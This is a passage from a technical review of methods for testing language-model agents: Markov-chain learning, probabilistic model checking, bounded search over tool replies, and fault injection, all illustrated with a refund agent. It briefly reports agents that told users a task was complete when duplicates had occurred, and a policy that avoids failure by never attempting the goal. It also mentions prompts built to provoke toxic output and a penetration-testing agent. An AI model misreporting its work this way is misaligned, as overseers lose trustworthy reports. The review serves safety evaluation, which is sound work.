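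Because of this last step, two points with the same label can remain separate states. For example, if customers' messages had labels such as "polite" and "insistent", Alergia could separate timeouts in polite conversations from timeouts in insistent ones, because different behavior follows them. The expert's predicates in ProbGuard and the clusters in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* would merge these timeouts unless the description of the current step already included tone. But Alergia needs enough examples to detect the difference, and it can't use distinctions missing from the labels.

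Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested this on an agent that tries to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 machines. In one learned chain, the agent exploited a usable weakness immediately after discovering it only 30% of the time, and otherwise kept exploring first. A person reading individual traces could easily miss this pattern.

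The learned chains also helped weaker models. A program followed the chain during each run and suggested one step at a time to a model with 14 billion parameters. The model gained access in 23 of 60 runs, compared with one of 60 without help. A smaller model improved from three successful runs to 17. These results are indirect evidence that the chains captured part of how to do the task, but they don't show whether the chains' probabilities are accurate.

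The method has no equivalent of the two tests for fit. If the language model puts two different results into one category, a developer might notice that a state in the diagram makes little sense, or that the agent's behavior after it seems inconsistent. Such errors are harder to notice in larger diagrams. Two of the learned chains had 57 and 41 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven for human readers by removing or merging parts that seemed unimportant for explaining success. They warn that merging can hide an important step.

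They leave formal verification of the chains to future work. The number of runs would limit what verification could establish. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or an average of about seven per state in the 57-state chain. By the bound used for clean records, a transition that never occurred in seven visits to a state could still have a probability of up to 35%.

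## Can a language model's own choices be enumerated?

The learned chains got their probabilities by counting what an agent had done in recorded runs. A language model's probabilities are available more directly, because the model computes one for every token in its vocabulary before it writes each token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives that text's exact probability. In principle, a program could list every text the model might write, add up the probabilities of those that cause a failure, and get the failure rate without sampling.

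A language model has a finite but enormous number of possible choices. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 3.4 × 10^22 different five-token sequences. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a language model as equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at about T^K, where T is the vocabulary size and K is the maximum context length. It estimates that only about T·b^(K−1) of these are sensible language, where b is the much smaller number of tokens that can plausibly follow a given text.

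Enumerating a language model's choices is feasible only if the text is short and there are few plausible tokens at each step. With three plausible tokens at every step, there are 243 sequences of five tokens but about 5 × 10^47 sequences of a hundred.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, measured how concentrated the probabilities are. Over 153 prompts, the three likeliest tokens at each step held more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models. Meta's Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. Their tool, LLMchecker, relies on this concentration:

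1. Give the language model a prompt and read the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a threshold α or there are k of them.
3. Make a new state for each kept token, consisting of the text so far plus that token. Send the rest of the probability to a single terminal state, where exploration stops.
4. Repeat for each new text until it is L tokens longer than the prompt.

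The result is a Markov chain. A separate program scores each text, for example on how far it leans toward male or female terms. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the chance of reaching a text with a particular score.

One experiment used the prompt "The player won because" to test the property that the continuation leans male at some point. The settings were α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens.

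| Model | States | Time to build and check | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 |
| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.0003 |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 0.0365 |

### What the explored probability proves

Let M be the total probability of the explored runs and F the total probability of those that fail. The other runs have a total probability of 1 − M, and anywhere from none to all of them may fail. The true failure probability p therefore satisfies

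F ≤ p ≤ F + 1 − M

LLMchecker reports the value of F, but Gross and colleagues do not report M, although their settings imply a minimum for it. If the cap k never cuts the list short, each step keeps at least α of the probability, so after five steps at α = 0.8, M is at least 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Llama's result of 0.0003 then means the true probability is between 0.0003 and 0.67. If the cap does cut the list short, M can be smaller and the range wider.

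The cap affected the result in at least one experiment. With Gemma 2B, two new tokens and α = 0.9, raising the cap from nine tokens to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the result from 0.004 to 0.005.

The reported values are exact for the shortened process, which Gross and colleagues set out to check. They are lower bounds for the language model itself, so a high value is more informative than a low one. For example, Gemma 7B has at least a 33% chance of closely reproducing the next words of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* when given its opening phrase. But we can't conclude from the table that Mistral leans male more often than Llama, because their possible ranges overlap almost completely.

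Dropping the least likely tokens is especially unhelpful when looking for rare failures, because they often begin with an unlikely token. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% requires exploring runs with a total probability above 99.9%. For runs of five tokens, this means keeping about 99.98% of the probability at each token, and for runs of a thousand tokens, about 99.9999%. By contrast, 18,445 ordinary samples would estimate Llama's probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, however long the texts were.

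### Exploring the likeliest texts first

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a given property. Their program keeps a list of unfinished texts with the probability of each, and always extends the most likely one. When a text is complete, a grading program checks whether it satisfies the property. The bounds differ by exactly the total probability of the unresolved texts, so the user can stop at any time and still have a correct range. They prove that no other order of exploration resolves every text above a chosen probability with fewer model evaluations.

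One study tested models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using prompts wrapped in instructions designed to provoke bad behavior. On one task, each model continued a text by up to 32 tokens, and a classifier checked the continuation for toxic language. The average chance of a toxic continuation was between 76% and 98% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

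For 279 of 300 prompts, the program proved that Llama had more than a 10% chance of a toxic continuation. A sampling method proved this for only 34 prompts, although it evaluated the model more than four times as often. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because the method could count only the exact probabilities of the different texts it had sampled. An ordinary confidence interval would probably have settled many more prompts from the same samples, with a small risk of error.

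On the toxicity task, the average gap between the bounds ranged from 22 to 39 percentage points across the five models. Bounds this far apart can identify a common failure but can't show that a failure is rare. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly as responses get longer.

Exploring only part of the tree can still reveal a very unlikely failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches look most harmful, and explores those first. For one dangerous request, generating about 1,000 tokens this way proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least four in 10 million. Sampling the same number of tokens found no harmful answer. The method gives only a lower bound on the chance of harm, so it cannot show that a model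 is safe.

### A small model that almost fits

Enumeration works much better for a specialized model with a small vocabulary. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, extended the earlier work to report the full range. One of their test cases, a version of GPT-2 that plans how to manufacture a part, has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and writes short sequences of operations such as milling and grinding. The extraction program drops any token with a probability below 0.5% and any text with a total probability below 0.01%.

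The best-trained version got every test sequence right when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the explored plans held 97.4% of the probability on average, and none had its operations in a forbidden order. The average chance of a plan with a forbidden order was therefore at most 2.6%. Spieker and colleagues note that finding a violation proves that one exists, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

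They also adapted counterexample-guided refinement to narrow the range. Each round reopens the dropped branches that hold the most probability. For a version trained on 30% of the data, five rounds reduced the median unexplored probability from 4.8% to 3.5%. A version trained on 1% of the data spreads its probability over many unlikely plans, and its median fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%.

The second test case, a model that writes chemical formulas, has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Its chains averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to extract. Even among the 90 prompts that led to at least one chemically valid molecule, finished formulas accounted for only about a quarter of the probability on average.

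### From tokens to actions

The refund agent's developer needs to know how likely the model is to look up the order, issue a refund or write to the customer, not how likely each wording is. The same tool call can appear as several token sequences, for instance with different spacing, so *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines an action's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that amount to that action.

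A developer can avoid this sum by giving each action a one-token code, such as A, B or C, and allowing only those codes as output. One evaluation of the model then gives the exact probabilities of all three actions. According to *Stateful CARS* (2026), this shortcut fails when labels have several tokens. For example, if the refund agent also had an action called "refund status", the first token "refund" could begin either that action or an actual refund.

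If each action had a one-token code, a single evaluation after a timeout could show that the refund agent has a 20% chance of retrying blindly, with no sampling error. This figure would hold only for that exact conversation, since a differently worded complaint could change it.

Most current agents also reason before they act, so the probability of a retry is an average over everything the model might write first. Calculating it exactly would again require enumerating the tree of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues handled reasoning models by sampling the reasoning and enumerating only the answer that followed. On coding tasks, when the reasoning contained a safe draft, the answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure after 22% of those drafts for one model and 49% for another. Reading the reasoning is therefore not a reliable substitute for checking the answer.

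### Asking the model once in every state

A tester can avoid token probabilities altogether by making the model deterministic. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by the team behind LLMchecker, does this with a fixed random seed, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. It needs a formal model of the environment, and works as follows:

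1. Describe the current state in a prompt and ask the language model for an action.
2. Read the action from the answer. If the answer is unusable, a default action can replace it.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities given by the environment.
4. Repeat for each new state until there are none left, then pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

This method covers every random outcome in the environment but only one choice by the model in each state. The tests used three small games. A taxi has to avoid running out of fuel, a player has to reach a goal on a frozen lake without falling through a hole, and a trader has to increase a sum of money without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure in each game, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

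| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Falls into the lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Network trained by trial and error | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

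Most checks took seconds or minutes, and the language model's answers accounted for most of that time. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, or about 15 minutes per state, and on the stock market it reached the five-hour limit.

### A perfect score for not trying

Mistral's policy never reaches the goal on the frozen lake, even though its zero looks like the best result in the table. The lake is a four-by-four grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Any route between them includes at least seven squares, and Mistral's policy reaches only four.

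One can work out the policy from the published counts. Each move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Only answering "up" every time keeps the walker within four squares with no risk of a hole. The walker is already at the top edge, so it slides back and forth along the top row. This policy gives ten transitions, the same number the tool found.

The trained network falls in 18% of the time because it is trying to cross. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 0.822 as the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. Even the best walker would therefore fail about 18% of the time, so the trained network is doing about as well as possible.

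The other zeros are hard to interpret too. In the taxi prompt, the model's only goal is to reach the gas station, and the listed actions don't include picking up or dropping off a passenger. A taxi that never runs out of fuel may therefore never carry anyone. DeepSeek's zero also includes two unusable answers in six states. A stock market trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt, and the results don't include the chance of reaching the target sum.

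A better property combines safety with success. Gross uses the "until" operator of temporal logic, which can express the requirement that the walker avoids the holes until it reaches the goal:

P≥0.8 [not in a hole U at the goal]

Here U stands for "until". A run counts only if it reaches the goal, so Mistral's policy would score zero. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be the probability that a customer owed one refund receives exactly one, so an agent that never issued refunds would fail.

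### Fixed seeds and missing memory

A fixed seed turns a model that sometimes makes a mistake into one that always or never makes it. Suppose the tool checks the refund agent, whose model retries blindly after 20% of timeouts. About four seeds in five would produce a policy that never retries blindly, and the tool would report a failure probability of zero. The remaining seeds would produce a policy that always does, with a failure probability of 0.5%. Both results would be correct for the policy checked, but neither would match the real agent's failure probability of 0.1%.

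Averaging over many seeds would give the right figure here, but that is sampling again. An exact result needs the probability of each action in every state. The team couldn't get these because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, didn't provide token probabilities at the time.

The tool also requires a policy without memory. Each prompt describes only the current state, not the model's earlier actions or reasoning. A developer can add selected facts from the log to the state, such as whether the last refund call returned an error, but adding the whole history vastly increases the number of states.

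On the frozen lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so a model shown every square it had visited could face up to 59,049 different histories after ten moves and 3.5 billion after twenty. Gemma 3n took three seconds to cover 17 states. At that speed, covering every history would take about three hours for ten moves and about 20 years for twenty.

These models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the prompts were simple, so their poor results are not evidence of what current agents would do. Larger models pose a different problem because many run on a company's servers and may not reveal token probabilities. Their behavior can also vary between runs even when the temperature is set to zero.

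In that case, a tester can list the states and sample the model's choice in each one. If the refund agent retried blindly in 60 of 300 trials after a timeout, the 95% interval for its retry rate would be about 16% to 25%. Multiplying that interval by the known timeout rate would give a failure rate between about 0.08% and 0.125%.

### Newer versions of the method

Work in 2026 has removed some of these limits, but not all of them together. Spieker and colleagues cover random sampling, but only for a single generated sequence, with no tool replies during generation. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a model checker to compute exact answers to questions such as which action is best in a given state, and compares a language model's answers with them. The best of three models passed 85% of the tests. These tests measure how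 well a model answers questions about an environment, and the policies involved still have no memory.

Gross takes the language model out of the running system. The model reads a formal description of the task and writes all the weights of a small neural network, which then makes the decisions. The network doesn't change after that, so Storm can check it exactly. Two much newer language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote 18 networks for three small tasks, and all 18 had the highest possible chance of success.

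The same experiments show why an average score is a poor guide to safety. In one run, a taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on low fuel. The first network always met this requirement. The language model then revised the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share of states where it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the revised network never met the requirement. One round of feedback from the model checker corrected this.

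This approach suits tasks that a short list of numbers can describe. The largest task had 16,496 states, and the networks were still deterministic and had no memory. A refund policy could work this way if it depended only on the payment record, but a network this small couldn't read a customer's complaint.

Exact checking of an agent that samples its actions and remembers its history remains largely undeveloped. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents. They suggest learning a Markov chain from an agent's traces and then checking the chain, which would bring back the problems of missing transitions and merged histories.

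## Can a tool-use tree be explored exhaustively to a fixed depth?

When a tree forks only at tool calls and tool replies, its size is easy to calculate. If an agent has a distinct actions at each step, and each action has r possible replies, the number of paths to depth d is

(a · r)^d

With three actions and four replies at each step, there are 12^6, or 2,985,984, paths at depth 6 and about 4 × 10^21 at depth 20. Depth affects the number of paths far more than the number of replies does. Halving the replies from four to two would still leave about 4 × 10^15 paths at depth 20.

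The refund agent's tree is smaller than this because a look-up has only one reply and a message ends the run. At each step, at most five combinations of call and reply let the run continue. That gives fewer than 15,625 paths of six tool calls, but the upper limit for twenty calls is about 95 trillion. A search to depth 3 would find the double refund even if the agent looks up the order first, but Amazon's 35-step data-loss bug would be far too deep to reach. As with bounded model checking, a search that finds no failures supports conclusions only about the depth searched.

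### Searching with and without the language model

A script can take the language model's place and propose every possible action in turn. This resembles model checking, except that the search runs the real harness code and can therefore catch programming mistakes that a formal model would leave out. Each path takes only the time needed to restore a saved state and run a tool. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that restores a saved state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. At that speed, 3 million restores take about an hour and a half, but the paths at depth 20 would take more than 200 billion years.

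Running the real language model costs much more. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with digital tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.389 per run and made nine calls on average, or about four cents a call. The 12-way tree has 271,453 decision points before depth 6, so asking the model once at each would cost about $12,000. Asking once would also show only one of the actions the model might choose at each point.

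The scripted search is therefore the cheaper way to test a harness, although, like model checking, it can return unrealistic counterexamples.

### What the search needs

Either kind of search needs:

- a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment, that a program can save and restore at any step
- tools that behave the same way whenever the program repeats a call from the same state
- a finite list of possible replies for each tool, including errors
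- a rule for treating differently worded calls as the same action
- an automatic check for failure

The refund agent can easily meet all of these requirements. Its shop and payment system fit in a small database, and the list of refund replies has four entries. Two refund calls count as the same action if they have the same order and amount, whatever reason the model gives. The failure check counts payments in the payment system's records.

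Other agents may need much more elaborate sandboxes. A coding agent changes files, installs packages and leaves programs running. Dong and colleagues explain that a sandbox has to restore files and running programs together, because restoring only the files leaves programs with contents in memory that no longer exist, and restoring only the programs leaves them working with files that have since changed.

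The DeltaBox sandbox saves only what has changed since the last save. In the coding searches that Dong and colleagues measured, one step changed 12.2% of the programs' memory on average and about 0.005% of the file data. Each save takes about 11 milliseconds and runs while the agent waits for the language model. Two existing sandboxes took around a second to save and about half a second to restore. Copying the files and replaying all earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore.

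Some tools keep far more in memory, such as the chip-design software in *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which can occupy tens of gigabytes. The system in that paper copies a running session by letting the copies share memory until one changes it. This cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. It needs no administrator rights or changes to the operating system. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a simpler approach for coding agents, which saves the files and the model's context after every turn, then starts each branch in a fresh virtual machine. It doesn't save the contents of memory, so it suits only harnesses that can rebuild everything else from the files and the context.

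Developers built these three systems to train agents or help them find better solutions. A search for failures needs the same operations, which are now fast enough that the language model is usually the bottleneck.

### Effects that a restore cannot undo

Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email or a payment. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, obtains approval and authorizes payment to one supplier, then restores the saved state to compare another supplier. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier too.

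Their solution is a record that the agent can't change and that survives every restore. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents, which also keeps its record of external effects when it restores a saved state. In a test, it is simpler to simulate the payment system inside the sandbox, so that a restore resets the payments along with everything else. With a real payment system, every branch with a refund would move real money.

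Zheng and colleagues also show that the text of two calls is not enough to tell whether they are the same action, so their record has to store which action each call refers to. They prove that two records with the same calls, actions and authorizations can require opposite decisions if these are linked differently. For the refund agent, two calls to refund $40 on the same order could be a refund and its retry, or separate refunds for two items at the same price. A rule that compares only order and amount would treat two separate refunds as one, so a shop that allows partial refunds needs an item number in the call.

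### Repeatable tools

Deterministic simulation testing can make everything except the language model repeatable. Database developers have used it for years, most famously for FoundationDB. They run the whole system inside a simulator that controls the clock, the order of messages and every random choice, all derived from one starting number. If a run fails, they can reproduce it exactly by using the same number again. The simulated clock can also skip hours of waiting.

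*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) applies much of this to agents. Its sandbox, Limbo, has six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and a clock that moves forward when the agent chooses to wait. Limbo can attach any of 12 faults to a chosen call, so every model can be tested on the same fault in the same situation. A program finds duplicates by reading a ledger of everything the services did, without relying on the agent's report. That matters because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

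The simulator does not control the language model. A tester can record the model's answers and replay them to reproduce a particular failure, but a new run may take a different path.

### The algorithm

With these pieces in place, a bounded search goes as follows:

1. Save the starting state, including the message log, the databases and the clock. Put it in a queue with a probability of 1 and a depth of 0.
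2. Take the state with the highest probability out of the queue and restore it.
3. Ask the language model for its next action several times. Group the answers that amount to the same action, and use each group's share as the action's probability.
4. For each action and each reply on the tool's list, restore the state again and carry out the action with that reply. Multiply the probabilities of the state, the action and the reply to get the probability of the new state.
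5. Run the failure check. If it finds a failure, record the path as a counterexample. If the run has ended or reached the depth limit, record it as clean.
6. Otherwise, look for an equal state at the same depth. If there is one, add the new probability to it and to anything already explored below it. If not, save the new state and add it to the queue.
7. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the budget runs out. Report the failures and the total probability left in the queue.

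Step 6 compares depths because a state with ten steps left has a larger tree below it than the same state with two steps left. Merging them could hide a failure that takes more than two steps to reach.

The agent could still be unsafe when the queue is empty, because step 3 samples the model. If 14 answers include no blind retry, the true rate of blind retries could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. To cover every choice, the program has to replace step 3 with the full list of actions.

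That replacement also means the state doesn't have to include the message log, so many paths lead to the same state and can be merged, as in model checking. Paths almost never merge with a real language model, because its next action can depend on the whole log.

After a timeout, the refund agent's log is the same whether or not the money moved, so the model's choices have the same probabilities in both cases. The tester can therefore collect one set of answers rather than two, and carry out each answer in both cases.

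*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) does this for agents that create issues, releases and other items in software projects. After a timeout and a look-up that finds nothing, the original request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without showing up yet. The benchmark records one decision by the model and replays it in all three situations, which shows whether a decision that worked in one of them did so only by luck. In one group of 40 decisions, 11 were retries without valid protection against duplicates. Each of them worked where the original request had failed and created a duplicate in the other two situations. The replays follow automatically from the decision, so they add no information about how often the model makes it.

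### Why the likeliest branches are not enough

A program can shrink the tree by keeping only the most likely branches at each step. If the branches it keeps hold 99% of the probability at each step, the explored paths hold 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the total probability after 20 steps. Even if the search finds no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 18%, because every unexplored path could end in failure.

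The cut also removes the wrong branches for this purpose. With the reply probabilities used earlier for the refund agent, success and refusal together make up exactly 99%, so the program would drop both timeouts and never reach the double refund.

Without the cut, the algorithm eventually reaches the timeouts, but only after many uneventful paths in which the agent looks up an order once more or phrases its plan differently. Likeliest-first order quickly narrows the range for the failure rate, but it is a poor way to look for failures that begin with an unusual reply.

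### Forcing the replies and sampling the model

The most practical compromise is to enumerate the environment's replies and sample the model's choices. There are few replies, and a program controls them. The model's choices are harder to list but easy to sample.

For the refund agent, forcing a timeout after payment cuts the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a double refund from about 2,995 to 14. The model retries without checking whether the payment went through after 20% of these timeouts, so the chance of seeing no double refund in 14 runs is 0.8^14, or about 4.4%.

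In a longer run, the abnormal reply could come at any step. Call each possible arrangement of abnormal replies a schedule. With 20 steps and three abnormal replies possible at each, there is one schedule without faults and 20 × 3 = 60 with exactly one, or 61 in all. Allowing a second fault adds 190 pairs of steps with nine combinations each, for a total of

1 + 60 + 190 × 9 = 1,771

There are about a trillion schedules without a limit on the number of faults. Limiting the faults works because it removes most of the tree but little of the probability. If every step had the refund call's reply probabilities, 91% of 20-step runs would have at most one fault and 98.7% would have at most two.

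Each cost in the table is the number of schedules times 14 repeats times the model's average cost per run in *NFTBench*, which is $0.389 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.009 for GPT-6 Luna.

| Faults allowed | Schedules | Runs | Cost with Opus 5.5 | Cost with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one | 61 | 854 | $332 | $8 |
| At most two | 1,771 | 24,794 | $9,645 | $223 |
| At most three | 32,551 | 455,714 | $177,273 | $4,101 |
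| Any number | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 | $6 trillion | $139 billion |

These figures are rough. The prices come from runs with about nine model calls each, so 20-step runs would probably cost at least twice as much. But a tester who can restore saved states doesn't have to rerun the steps before a fault, which saves about half the steps when each run has one fault. Branches from the same saved state all share the model's earlier choices, as in the splitting methods, so the tester should begin from several different fault-free runs.

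Customer-service runs cost about the same. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, ran 555 business tasks for $191.00 with Claude Opus 5 (34 cents a task) and $16.12 with Gemini 3.8 Flash (three cents a task). These figures exclude the cost of the language models that play the customer and grade the replies.

Fourteen repeats are enough only to catch a common mistake. If the model retried blindly after 1% of timeouts, each schedule would need 299 repeats. The 61 schedules with at most one fault would then take 18,239 runs and cost about $7,100 with Opus 5.5. A sensible tester would run most of the repeats where a mistake could do harm, such as just after a payment, and few after a failed look-up.

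### How current tests inject faults

Most published tests choose faults at random. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail and drew the type of failure from a fixed list, with timeouts at 30% and empty replies at 2%. An empty reply occurred in 0.4% of calls, so a tester would need 748 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester who works from a list of faults can trigger an empty reply deliberately instead of waiting for one to occur.

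Random faults also accumulate in long runs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault rate at each tool step. At a rate of 10%, a 20-step run has a 27% chance of exactly one fault and a 61% chance of two or more. This is a reasonable test of how an agent handles multiple faults, but it makes it harder to tell which fault caused a failure. The paper generates its random faults from fixed seeds, so other methods can be tested on the same faults.

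A fault injector may leave out the dangerous case, where the tool runs but the agent sees a timeout. For a "recoverable" fault, the injector in *ReliabilityBench* returns an error message without running the tool. If it treats timeouts this way, no test includes a timeout after payment. Li notes that earlier fault-injection tests did not track whether a failed request had taken effect. To cover both cases, a tester has to list "timeout" twice, once with the tool running and once without.

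A planned fault may also never occur. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of recovery from tool faults, analyzed only 1,694 of its 1,920 trials because the fault never occurred in the rest. Timeouts occurred in 99% of the trials where they were planned, but a fault that made one tool unavailable occurred in only 71%, since the agent did not always call that tool. Similarly, if a fixed schedule places a timeout at step 15, an agent that finishes in eight steps never encounters it. The bounded search avoids this problem because it creates a branch only when the agent makes a call.

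Developers can add faults without changing the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It reads each call, decides whether to inject a fault, passes on or alters the reply, and records what it did. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with real tools, then reruns it with one reply changed. Calls that match the recording get the recorded reply, but once the agent takes a new path, its calls go to the real tools. This is convenient for reproducing a known problem, but the real tools may have changed since the recording, so a search over thousands of branches needs to restore the tools' actual state.

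According to Huo and colleagues, agent frameworks still rarely let developers inject faults, and testing frameworks offer only limited support for replaying runs. For now, each team has to do much of this work itself.

### What listing the faults has found

Li's main experiment comes close to enumerating single faults. It tested nine language models on two versions of each of 12 tasks, with each of 11 kinds of fault at every request where a fault could matter. Including fault-free runs and some extra cases, there were 7,484 runs, about one per combination.

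When a request had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models created a duplicate only 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they created a duplicate 56% of the time, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still created duplicates.

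The repaired refund harness also has this pending-payment failure. If the list of replies had left out late requests, the same models would have looked almost perfect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking before a retry reduces duplicates. Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can rule them out if there is no known limit on how late a request can take effect. When every request could carry an identifier that made repeats harmless, the models used it in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

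Late effects also make the list of replies longer. A delay can have any length, but all that matters is when the effect arrives relative to the agent's actions. For one late payment in a 20-step run, there are 210 combinations of the step that requests it and the step after which it arrives, so a tester can cover them all.

Li repeated 868 runs under identical conditions, and the two runs agreed on whether there was a duplicate 96% of the time. For these models and faults, one run per combination was therefore mostly enough to show the outcome. But small changes in wording can have a large effect. When Li removed a sentence telling the agent to do everything exactly once, the duplicate rate for faults that a check can resolve rose from 12% to 22%. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described an invalid one as an "Alternative key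 string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Testing every fault under one wording therefore provides little evidence about how an agent will behave under another.

### Comparing branches from the same checkpoint

Finding a failure takes far fewer runs than deciding which of two actions works better. A developer might want to know whether, after a timeout, the refund agent should retry, check the order or hand the case to a person. To compare these actions, the developer could restore the same saved state, or checkpoint, many times and try each one.

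Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, calculate how many branches this takes. Their rule declares one action the best only if its observed success rate exceeds that of every other action by more than 2ρ, where

ρ = √(ln(2A/δ) / (2n))

Here A is the number of actions, n is the number of branches per action, and δ is the allowed chance of a wrong declaration. With three actions and δ = 0.05, the required gap is 39 percentage points at 64 branches per action and 27 points at 128.

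In tests on simulated outcomes with known success rates, when the best action was better by 40 points, the rule identified it 40.5% of the time with 64 branches and 97.9% with 128. When the best action was better by only six points, the rule identified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 branches per action. With three actions and δ = 0.05, the gap the rule requires falls to six points only at about 2,660 branches per action.

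The rule is cautious because it has to work for any success rates. An ordinary comparison of two rates near 50% would still need about 1,100 branches of each action for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Xu and colleagues say that differences of five to ten points are typical in experiments on agent recovery, so most evaluations are too small to identify the better action reliably.

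Smaller tests sometimes report how often repeated comparisons pick the same winner, which can be badly misleading. Xu and colleagues restarted agents from 12 failed command-line tasks, trying each of three recovery actions eight times with each of three models, for 864 runs. When each comparison used one run per action, GPT-5.6 Luna's comparisons agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The comparisons agreed because every action had failed, which counted as a tie.

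They also prove that the sequence of winners can't distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from rates of 20% and 10%, so a tester has to report the success rates themselves. The tester should also record which checkpoint each branch came from. When Xu and colleagues shuffled those labels in one set of results, 8% to 13% of the conclusions changed.

For a safety property, the developer often doesn't need to compare which action works better on average. One confirmed double refund is enough to justify a block in the harness.

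### Open-ended arguments, websites and long tasks

The count of three actions assumes that each action has one form. Refund amounts multiply the actions just as they multiply the states in model checking, and the number of possible messages to a customer has no useful limit. A tester can group amounts by the distinctions the rules make, such as below, equal to or above the price paid. A coding agent that writes its own commands can write too many different ones to list. The program can still run each command the model proposes, compare the resulting files and count commands with the same effect as one, but this doesn't show what else the model might have done.

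Live websites meet almost none of the requirements on the list. A tester can't save or restore someone else's site, its pages may change between visits, and nobody has a complete list of what it might return. Recorded pages help only while the agent follows the recorded path.

Simulating the tools restores control, but the simulation may be wrong. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model to simulate tools, and its replies were correct in 94% of stress tests. If errors were equally common in ordinary use and independent of one another, only 29% of 20-call runs would be error-free. Some of the failures found in a search would then come from the simulation rather than the agent.

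Long tasks make even the single-fault search expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests extended command-line work, models averaged 262.5 calls, 94 minutes and $48.40 per task. With three possible faults at each of 262 steps, there are 787 schedules with at most one fault. Running each schedule 14 times would cost about $530,000 and take two years if the runs were sequential. Allowing two faults raises the cost to about $209 million. Restoring saved states would halve the single-fault cost, but even half is far too much for one task.

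A tester can instead explore part of a long task by saving the state just before a risky action and searching the next few steps. This may be the best option for coding agents. It can find local mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory after an error message, but it will miss a failure that depends on two events a hundred steps apart.

### Several agents at once

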